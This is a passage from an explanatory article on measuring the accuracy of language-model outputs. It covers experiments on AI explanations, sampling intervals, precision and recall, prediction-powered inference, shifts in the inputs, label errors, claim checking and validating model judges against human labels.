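The study can't rule out modest effects in either direction. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so even the drop from 49% to 39% in the share identified could be due to chance. The analysts also went through the conditions in stages, with the explanations last, so practice may have affected the comparison. Still, the experiment improved on an earlier one with the same three analysts and explanation methods, which had found that explanations made decisions more accurate. The earlier experiment used equal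 numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions and counted all errors as equally costly. Accuracy alone was a poor measure of the analysts' work at the newer experiment's 15% fraud rate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared the effects of explanations and confidence. They combined data from two experiments in which a total of 242 online participants decided on loan or job applications with advice from an AI. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and an explanation, which was either a feature attribution or a more general description of the model, such as rules.

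When the AI was right, participants who saw low AI confidence and a general explanation had an estimated 49% chance of deciding correctly in the fitted model. High confidence raised that to 73% (odds ratio 2.83), and a feature-based explanation raised it to 59% (odds ratio 1.46). Confidence therefore mattered more than the type of explanation, but these results cover only cases where the AI was right, so they measure willingness to follow it. The researchers had balanced the cases for correctness and confidence, so high confidence did not indicate a right answer in the cases participants saw.

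When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of the explanation type depended on how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. Compared with the other type, feature-based explanations multiplied the odds of copying the error by 0.39 among those who enjoy it less and by about 2 among those who enjoy it more. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.041), but it is based on only 133 decisions. Every group saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either type was better than none.

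### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Like most of the meta-analyses cited here, it measures effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.62 when the AI came with an explanation and by 0.65 when it did not. The combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. In both comparisons, the difference between having an explanation and not having one was not statistically significant.

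That analysis compares different experiments. Haag (2026) also looked at direct comparisons between AI advice with and without explanations, involving 7,706 participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* covers 27 articles and reports that explanations added only small gains. Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

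The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 on average, and by significantly more when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). Explanations from current models may be more useful than the feature scores in older experiments. But this result is exploratory, one of many comparisons made without correcting for their number, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working without AI, so it can come from following good advice more often. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help still did worse, by 0.35, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

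*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that explanations help when participants are also told the right answer after each case. In experiments with explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was +0.30, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The difference between these conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

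This fits the argument about rates. Someone who is told the right answer after every case builds up a sample of checked cases and can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. But the evidence is tentative, because only 24 effects came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random.

### An experiment for practitioners

These studies measured how well people decided individual cases, but a practitioner also wants to know whether explanations improve estimates of the model's overall accuracy. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful starting point. It uses a model with systematic mistakes that people can find and correct, and measures how accurately people predict, how well they understand the model and whether they identify its errors. In a pilot with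 42 participants, two groups received different kinds of assistance with explanations. Both outperformed the model, but there was no difference in performance between them.

An experiment that answered the practitioner's question would recruit people who build systems on language models, and use outputs whose correctness the researchers already know. It would include several versions of the abstract labeller, with accuracies of perhaps 70%, 85% and 95%, so that a participant could not do well by always guessing the same figure. The researchers would assign participants at random to one of these groups, with the same time limit for all:

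- outputs only
- outputs with explanations
- outputs with a metric, such as the model's accuracy on 200 checked abstracts
- outputs with both explanations and the metric
- outputs with explanations that belong to other abstracts, as a placebo

Each participant would first estimate the share of the model's labels that are correct across the whole collection, and the researchers would score how far that estimate is from the true share. Participants would then accept or reject individual labels. The researchers would report separately how often participants accepted correct and incorrect labels, along with the time they took and their confidence.

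The two tasks need different samples. Participants estimating accuracy should see errors at their natural rate, or the outputs would mislead them. But at 95% accuracy, someone who judges 40 labels sees only two wrong ones on average, which is too few to measure false acceptance well. The second task could therefore include more errors, as long as the researchers tell participants so and don't treat the resulting scores as performance in normal use. Half of each group could also learn the right answers during practice, which would test Berger and colleagues' suggestion directly.

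To make the comparison fair to explanations, the researchers should also ask participants to estimate the model's accuracy on abstracts from a new journal, where the old score may no longer apply. If participants only had to estimate accuracy on the collection that produced the metric, the group that saw the metric could just repeat it. On the new journal, someone who had learned from an explanation that the model relies on the word "randomisation" might foresee a drop in accuracy that the old score does not reflect. If explanations add useful information to metrics, the group with both should make better estimates for the new journal than the group with the metric alone.

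## Measuring accuracy with labelled samples

The metric in such an experiment would come from a labelled sample. The data scientist draws 200 of the 20,000 abstracts at random and runs the model on them. A qualified reader, who doesn't see the model's labels, decides which of the 200 report a trial. If the reader and the model agree on 170, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

### Sampling error

A different 200 abstracts would have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several procedures in simulations of text classification, and the Wilson interval was among the more accurate. For *k* correct labels out of *n*, its two ends are

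[ *k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √( *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4 ) ] / (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 170 correct out of 200, the interval runs from 79% to 89%. Four times as many labels would halve its width: 680 out of 800 gives 82% to 87%. The size of the whole collection hardly matters, so 200 random abstracts are about as informative about two million as about 20,000.

Very small samples give much less precise estimates. Suppose the data scientist checks nine random outputs and all are correct. A model with accuracy *a* gets nine out of nine right with probability *a*⁹, which is 5% when *a* = 0.05^(1/9) = 0.72. Nine correct outputs are therefore compatible with an accuracy as low as about 72% (the one-sided 95% lower bound). To raise that bound to 95%, the data scientist would need 59 correct outputs out of 59.

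A more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* is the sample size, gives 80% to 90% for the 200 abstracts, nearly the same as Wilson's. For nine out of nine it gives 100% to 100%, which would mean the model is never wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for language model evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals performed well even on smaller samples.

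All these intervals estimate accuracy on the wider collection. The model's accuracy on the 200 abstracts is exactly 85%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, calls the first quantity generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

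The formulas also assume that the data scientist drew each abstract separately. If they took 20 abstracts from each of ten journals, one journal with unusual wording could cause many errors at once, and the true margin would be wider than the calculated one. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

### When few abstracts report a trial

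Accuracy counts every label equally, which is misleading when one kind of label is rare. Suppose 20 of the 200 abstracts report a trial, and the labels break down as follows (invented counts):

| | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a trial | 14 | 6 |
| Reports no trial | 24 | 156 |

The model is right on 14 + 156 = 170 abstracts, or 85%, yet always answering "no" would score 90%. Precision and recall expose the difference:

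precision = right "yes" labels / all "yes" labels = 14 / 38 = 37%

recall = right "yes" labels / all real trials = 14 / 20 = 70%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 48%

The model that always answers "no" has a recall of zero. F1 is useful for ranking models because it is low whenever precision or recall is low, but it doesn't show which one is low. A model with 70% precision and 37% recall would have the same F1. That model would suit a publisher that wants few false alarms, but not one that wants to find every trial.

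The estimates of recall and precision are less certain than the estimate of accuracy because they are based on fewer abstracts. With only 20 trials in the sample, the Wilson interval for recall runs from 48% to 85%. The interval for precision runs from 23% to 53%. The data scientist could find more trials by searching for "randomised", but the model probably labels those correctly already, so adding them would inflate the recall. A larger random sample would add trials without this bias.

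F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and records how much the score varies. Anglin found the standard version unreliable on small samples, as did Bowyer and colleagues. Anglin suggests adding a few imaginary cases of each kind before redrawing, while Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported such metrics for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty.

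### Comparing two prompts on the same abstracts

Suppose the data scientist rewrites the prompt, and the model now gets 180 of the 200 abstracts right instead of 170. If the two scores had come from separate samples, the 95% interval for the five-point gain would run from −1.5 to 11.5 points. But the model labelled the same abstracts with both prompts, so the data scientist can compare the two results for each abstract.

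McNemar's test does this by counting only the abstracts that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. If the new prompt fixes *b* errors and introduces *c* new ones,

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The other abstracts drop out because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, items on which both results agree carry no information about a difference. The new prompt could have gained its ten abstracts in different ways:

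| Errors fixed | Errors introduced | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 15 | 2.0 | 0.15 |

The scores are 85% and 90% in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that the new prompt is better. Someone who saved only the totals couldn't tell the two cases apart.

When the prompts' results differ on only a few items, an exact calculation is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.039. Twenty items are enough here only because the gain is large, at 35 percentage points.

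Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on one sample also tends to overstate its accuracy. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 85% and made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 90% on 200 abstracts by luck alone. A fair estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy requires a new sample.

### Accuracy estimates from confidence

Qualified readers are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. The simplest is to average the model's confidence *c* over all *N* outputs:

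estimated accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *c*ᵢ.

If the confidence scores are calibrated, an average of 0.86 over the 20,000 labels means that about 86% are right. Correcting uncalibrated scores requires some answers that have been checked. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) used around 300 labelled items to fit a correction. With the corrected scores, accepting only answers with a confidence above some level *q* kept the error rate below 1 − *q* for most models and benchmarks.

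Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method based on a threshold. On a labelled sample, software finds the confidence level *t* for which

share of outputs with confidence below *t* = share of outputs that are wrong.

In the sample of 200, 30 labels were wrong, so *t* is the confidence level that 30 labels fall below, say 0.71. These needn't be the 30 wrong labels, because only the counts have to match. The estimated error rate on new inputs is the share of labels with confidence below the same *t*. If 3,400 of the 20,000 labels fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 17%, and the estimated accuracy is 83%. On a range of image and language datasets, this method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods.

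*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) used a second model to predict a language model's accuracy on a new set of questions from its confidence scores. The predictions for OPT-13B, an older language model, were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points with 200 unlabelled multiple-choice questions and 2.6 points with 1,000.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

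Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The machine labels could be verdicts from a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Let *Y* be 1 if the human reader finds a label correct and 0 if not, and let *f* be the judge's verdict on the same label, also 1 or 0. The reader checks *n* labels, and the judge grades those and *N* others. Then

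estimated accuracy = (average of *f* over the *N* other labels) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* checked labels).

The second average shows how much the judge overrates the model, and subtracting it removes the judge's bias. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √( variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N* ).

Suppose the reader finds 170 of the 200 sampled labels correct and the judge approves 180. The judge approves 12 wrong labels and rejects 2 right ones, so it overrates the model by 10 labels in 200, or five percentage points. If it approves 91% of the other 19,800 labels, subtracting those five points gives an accuracy estimate of 86%, with a margin of 3.6 points either way. The reader's 200 checks alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and matching the combined method would take about 370 checks.

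A bad judge can widen the margin of error. If it approved 25 wrong labels and rejected 15 right ones, it would still overrate the model by five points, but the margin would grow to 6.2. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight that the software computes from the data. For a useless judge, the weight is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

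Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, calculated the share of human labels that a judge saves. With the best weight and many unchecked outputs, this share is about the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. They derived this for comparisons of translation systems, but the algebra is the same for a single model's accuracy. In the example, the good judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.70 with the reader's, so it saves about half of the labels. The bad judge's correlation is 0.09, so it saves about 1%.

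The judge must also be independent of the checked sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to build and correct a predictor makes its errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. So the data scientist shouldn't use the same 200 abstracts both to adjust the judge's instructions until it agrees with the reader and to correct the judge.

### When the inputs change

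Suppose the publisher buys a genetics journal with 1,000 abstracts, 250 of which use Mendelian randomisation and report no trial. The model labels all 250 "yes" with 95% confidence, and the judge makes the same mistake. On the other 750 abstracts, the model is right 88% of the time, so its accuracy on the journal is 66%. The data scientist might get these estimates (again invented):

| Method | Estimated accuracy |
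|---|---|
| Average confidence (0.89) | 89% |
| Threshold from the old sample (100 labels fall below it) | 90% |
| Judge's approval rate (93%), corrected with the old sample | 88% |
| 50 newly checked abstracts (33 correct) | 66% (interval 52% to 78%) |

Averaging the confidences fails because a confidence of 95% no longer means that 95% of the labels are right. The threshold fails because the new errors have confidences above it. Prediction-powered inference fails because it requires the checked and unchecked labels to come from the same population, and its correction is based on the judge's mistakes on the old abstracts. Fifty new human labels are more than enough to reveal the problem, though too few for a precise estimate.

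No formula can determine the model's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption about how they differ from the old ones. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds even for someone who knows everything about the old inputs and their right answers, and has all the new inputs. If the publisher stops counting trial protocols, for example, the accuracy changes but the abstracts and confidence scores do not.

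Confidence scores deteriorate in practice. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that find names in financial text, then moved them to news and tweets. The AUROC of one model's confidence fell from 0.922 to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A small generative model's AUROC fell less, from 0.801 to 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. A confidence score based on agreement among repeated answers stayed close to the true accuracy at low and middle levels. At the highest level the relationship reversed, because the model could give the same wrong answer every time.

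A separate model trained to predict which answers are right also becomes less reliable when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that such predictors learn which kinds of question are easy in their training data, and that this knowledge doesn't transfer to different questions. The average log-probability of the output tokens, which requires no training, remained much more reliable on those questions.

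### Improving prompts without checked answers

Some people skip the labelled sample and edit a prompt until its outputs seem good. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested whether this works. The 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, knew language models well, but only five had used them to label data. Each wrote a prompt asking GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale, then revised it at least four times.

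Participants saw either 10 or 50 labelled tweets per round, and half could choose to see GPT-4o's explanations of its labels. At the end, participants rated 50 tweets themselves. He et al. used these ratings to measure how accurate each version of the prompt was by the participant's own standards.

| Group | First prompt | After four revisions | Participants who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54.2% | 55.3% | 9 of 20 |
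| 50 tweets per round | 52.0% | 53.6% | 6 of 10 |
| 10 tweets per round | 56.4% | 57.0% | 3 of 10 |
| With explanations | 59.0% | 56.3% | 2 of 8 |
| Without explanations | 51.0% | 54.7% | 7 of 12 |

Ten participants ended up with less accurate prompts than they had started with, and one saw no change. With only 50 tweets to measure each prompt, a difference of a few points in one person's score means little, so the results are best read as showing no reliable change in either direction. The participants had no way to notice this, and on average they still gave the tool 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

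The comparison between participants with and without explanations is much weaker evidence. Two people turned the explanations off or never used them, and He and colleagues moved them to the group without explanations, so assignment was no longer random. The group with explanations also started eight points higher, which left it more room to fall by chance. Fisher's exact test on 2 of 8 and 7 of 12 gives p = 0.20. Participants who saw explanations agreed more with one another in their final ratings, which suggests that the explanations influenced what they thought the right answer was, and therefore affected the measure of accuracy.

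Sentiment is also more subjective than whether an abstract reports a trial, and experienced practitioners might have done better. He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before starting on the prompt. A sample of that size would reveal a large drop in accuracy, but a gain of two or three points would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

No participant saw an accuracy score while revising, so the study can't show how much a score would have helped or whether it would have helped more than explanations. Nelen's study has the same gap. The case for metrics still depends mainly on sampling statistics.

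Practitioners who buy a finished product may have no measurements of its accuracy. For *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), Court, Downing and Elsner visited a US emergency call centre that had begun using machine translation for text messages in 55 languages. The supplier had given the staff in charge of the system no evaluation data, and nobody was checking the translations after the launch.

### Faults in the test set

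Mistakes in the labels distort the measured accuracy. Suppose the human reader mislabels 5% of abstracts, independently of the model's mistakes. A model that is 95% accurate will then agree with the reader on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of abstracts, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question also match. Labelling more abstracts in the same way won't correct this underestimate. If the reader and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy will be too high instead.

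Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong in a standard dataset for testing document classification. The dataset consists of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters and invoices. The share of wrong labels ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best reported model matches 98.8% of the labels. If the pages used for testing have the same share of wrong labels as the whole dataset, this model must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3% of them, so its real accuracy is at most 90.7%.

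Models can match so many wrong labels partly because 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data. The pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only features of these codes was right 69% of the time. Models that rely on such shortcuts do worse on documents from other sources, where those that used only the page image lost up to 28 points. Faults can also lower a score. After Larson and Leach corrected all the faults together and retrained 13 models, every model's accuracy rose, by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

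A language model may likewise have seen a public benchmark and its answers during training. Fresh labels from the publisher's own reader avoid that problem, but the overall accuracy doesn't show whether the model fails on one part of the collection. Suppose 20 of the 200 sampled abstracts are in Spanish, and the model labels 10 of those correctly and 160 of the other 180. The overall accuracy is still 85%, but it is 50% on the Spanish abstracts and 89% on the rest. With only 20 Spanish abstracts, the interval for the Spanish accuracy runs from 30% to 70%, so the data scientist would have to label more of them.

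The call centre's translation tool shows how easily a test can miss such a group. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area write their text messages in the Latin alphabet. The tool could get an excellent score on a test of Nepali sentences in Devanagari that included no messages like theirs.

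## Evaluating generated text, and where explanations fit in

A labelled sample yields an accuracy figure only if a reader can mark each output right or wrong. That is straightforward for a "yes" or "no" label, but not for a summary or a chatbot's reply. An abstract has many acceptable summaries, so no answer key can list them all. A summary can also be partly right, for example if it names the correct disease but gives the wrong number of patients. When a model answers from retrieved documents, the search may fetch the wrong document, or the model may misstate what is in the right one. If the document is out of date, the answer can match it and still be false.

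People who evaluate generated text therefore use substitutes for accuracy. They compare the wording with a reference text, check the text claim by claim, have experts apply a rubric, or ask another language model to grade it.

### Overlap with a reference text

The simplest substitutes count shared words. Someone writes a reference summary, and software measures how closely the model's wording matches it. ROUGE-1, the most basic form of ROUGE, is a kind of recall:

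ROUGE-1 recall = words of the reference that also appear in the output / words in the reference.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is closer to precision:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The brevity penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

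Suppose the reference is "The trial enrolled 204 patients". Full BLEU would give both outputs zero because neither shares four words in a row with the reference, so the table uses a version that counts only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-1 recall | BLEU (words and pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 patients | No | 80% | 0.63 |
| Researchers recruited 204 people | Yes | 20% | 0 |

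Both scores are higher for the wrong sentence. Averaging over a large test set makes them less erratic but doesn't remove this weakness. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, make the same objection about explanations of software failures, where correct explanations can differ widely in wording and one that shares many words with the reference can get the cause wrong. Newer scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words, so "recruited" can match "enrolled", but 240 may match 204 nearly as well.

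### Checking a summary claim by claim

Claim checking measures content instead of wording. *CLATTER* (2025) prompts a model to split a text into sentences, split each sentence into statements that can't be divided further, and check every statement against the source document. A prompt in *TriQua* (2026) adds rules for leaving out text such as "Here is the summary", which makes no claim about the world.

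Suppose an abstract reports that researchers randomly assigned 204 adults with high blood pressure to a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Blood pressure fell further with the drug, and three people stopped taking it because of dizziness. The model generates this text: "In a 12-week trial, 240 adults with high blood pressure took a new drug or a placebo. The drug lowered blood pressure and caused no side effects."

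| Claim in the summary | Supported by the abstract? |
|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Yes |
| 240 adults took part | No (204) |
| They had high blood pressure | Yes |
| They took a new drug or a placebo | Yes |
| The drug lowered blood pressure | Yes |
| The drug caused no side effects | No (dizziness) |

Four of the six claims are right, so the claim precision is 67%. Precision doesn't account for omissions, so an expert can measure those by listing the facts a good summary needs, which might be the number of participants, their condition, the comparison, the main result and the side effects. The summary gets three of these five right, a recall of 60%. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) cites earlier work on both ideas. The pyramid method, from 2004, evaluates what content a summary includes, and FActScore, from 2023, measures factual precision.

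The 67% depends on how the text was split into claims. Checking whole sentences would give 0%, because both contain an error. A finer split that added "the participants were adults" and "the study was a trial" would give 75%. A split that missed the claim about side effects would give 80%, which is why *DecMetrics* (2025) tests whether the claims together cover the original text. Coarse splits can also hide errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to accept multi-part statements when the evidence supported only part of them.

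A high accuracy score can make a faulty set of summaries look safe, much as an explanation that highlights sensible words can make a wrong label look right. If 95% of claims are correct, each summary contains six claims, and errors are independent, about 26% of summaries still contain at least one error. The score also gives a wrong duration the same weight as a false assurance that a drug has no side effects. Court and colleagues warn that people without experience of evaluation may take a high score to mean that no critical errors remain.

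### Rubrics and agreement between raters

A rubric lets experts give more weight to the errors that matter. A rubric for the trial summaries could require the right number of participants, the right main result and a mention of any serious side effect, and a summary that missed any of these would fail.

Porbeck and colleagues judged explanations of software failures on six yes-or-no criteria: whether the explanation was readable, identified the right problem, gave a coherent causal chain, suggested concrete next steps, referred to the code, and was brief. They could compute some of these directly. An explanation passed on readability if a standard formula put it at or below a twelfth-grade reading level, and on references if it pointed to the code at least twice. Such checks are quick to run and consistent, but an explanation can pass the reference check even if it is wrong about the code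 it cites.

Experts who apply the same rubric also disagree. Percentage agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they choose their few failures at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people decided whether model responses showed particular rubric violations, with two people on each of 90 items. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76) and with a model judge 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71). Against this human baseline, the judge appears to be about as consistent with people as they are with one another.

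### What a model judge's rating measures

Checking hundreds of summaries against their abstracts takes days, so practitioners often use a model judge instead. The judge receives the output and a question or rubric, usually with the source, and returns a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on how the question is worded.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines explanations of refused requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

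Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain why requests were refused under seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and US benefits. An explanation counted as good if changing the facts it cited, without changing the request, could reverse the decision. Once a model had listed the facts each explanation cited, software could determine this exactly from the rules. Three language models then each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were correct and whether acting on them would work.

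| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC of the correctness rating | AUROC of the "would it work" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Most explanations received passing correctness ratings, which isn't a mistake in itself, since most of them did name a real reason for the refusal. But the ratings barely distinguished the explanations that named a real reason from those that didn't, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56. Asking about the outcome helped the two better judges a lot and the third much less. Only the exact check showed which judges were good enough.

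Correctness ratings may do better elsewhere, because these results come from refusals with several possible reasons, the kind of case where a true explanation is most likely to be useless. The lesson for the trial summaries is to replace "Is this summary accurate?" with a question about their purpose, such as "Would a doctor who read only this summary be wrong about the drug's benefits or risks?"

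Judges can also overlook changes that should alter their verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others, according to human annotators, changed the correct verdict. With thresholds set so that style edits rarely changed the verdict, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They detected edits that made a claim broader more reliably than edits that made it more certain. For example, they might miss a change from "may lower blood pressure" to "substantially lowers blood pressure" in a trial summary.

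The data scientist can run a similar test by inserting one wrong number or deleting one "may" in each of 50 good summaries, then counting how many of the judge's verdicts change. Rewording the same summaries without changing their meaning would show whether the verdicts also change when they should not.

### Validating a judge against human labels

Edited examples show what a judge can miss, but not how often it errs on real outputs. To estimate that error rate, the data scientist draws a random sample of the model's summaries and has qualified people label them using the judge's instructions, without seeing its verdicts. At least two people should label some of the same summaries to show how much agreement is possible.

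How often a model agrees with human labels can depend on who does the labelling. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators each checked a separate sample of about 100 claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first annotator 94.1% of the time and with the second 82.4%, partly because it rejected 12 claims that the second had accepted.

Overall agreement can hide poor performance on one kind of output. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a judge sorted model responses into categories, and one person labelled 105 of them. The judge's overall agreement with this person was 69%. It matched 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled compliance, but only 5 of the 27 labelled safe help.

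For a pass-or-fail judge, the two acceptance rates used earlier for human readers are the most informative figures. If *h* is the share of correct outputs the judge approves, *f* the share of incorrect ones it approves, and *a* the model's true accuracy, then

approval rate = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 as an example:

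| True accuracy | Share the judge approves |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

The judge flatters weak models and underrates strong ones, so an improvement from 75% to 95% looks like 12 points instead of 20. Solving the equation for *a* gives a correction:

estimated accuracy = (approval rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is the difference between the two acceptance rates. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error in the estimates of *h* and *f*.

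Human labels spent on such a correction could instead measure the model directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs has to be right more than 85% of the time before the correction can give the more precise estimate. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time loses to direct labelling when the model's accuracy is above about 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies met the condition. (PPI++ avoids this loss by giving a poor judge little weight.)

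The correction still works when the model's accuracy changes, provided that *h* and *f* stay the same, but these can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Based on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting both models' scores with the same *h* and *f* widened that gap to 33 points. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Someone who compares two models, or two prompts that produce very different summaries, should therefore validate the judge on both.

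#### When a judge can replace a person

For some texts, the only correct label is what people think of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares an LLM judge with each human annotator in turn, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost, and approves it if it does better than at least half of them. The test requires the same people to label every item, a requirement that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed in *AltRA-Test*. Their test takes three or more human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures agreement again. The judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than about 10%.

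Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 cases (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a judge's success on someone else's data is weak evidence that it will work on trial summaries. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so many teams could run it.

A judge that passes is a reasonable substitute for a typical annotator, who may also be wrong. Judges can also agree with people for poor reasons. Chen and colleagues found that a simple rule based only on surface features such as length could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when more than one rating is reasonable, a judge that ranks among the best under one way of collecting ratings can rank among the worst under another.

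### Eight practitioners with metrics and explanations

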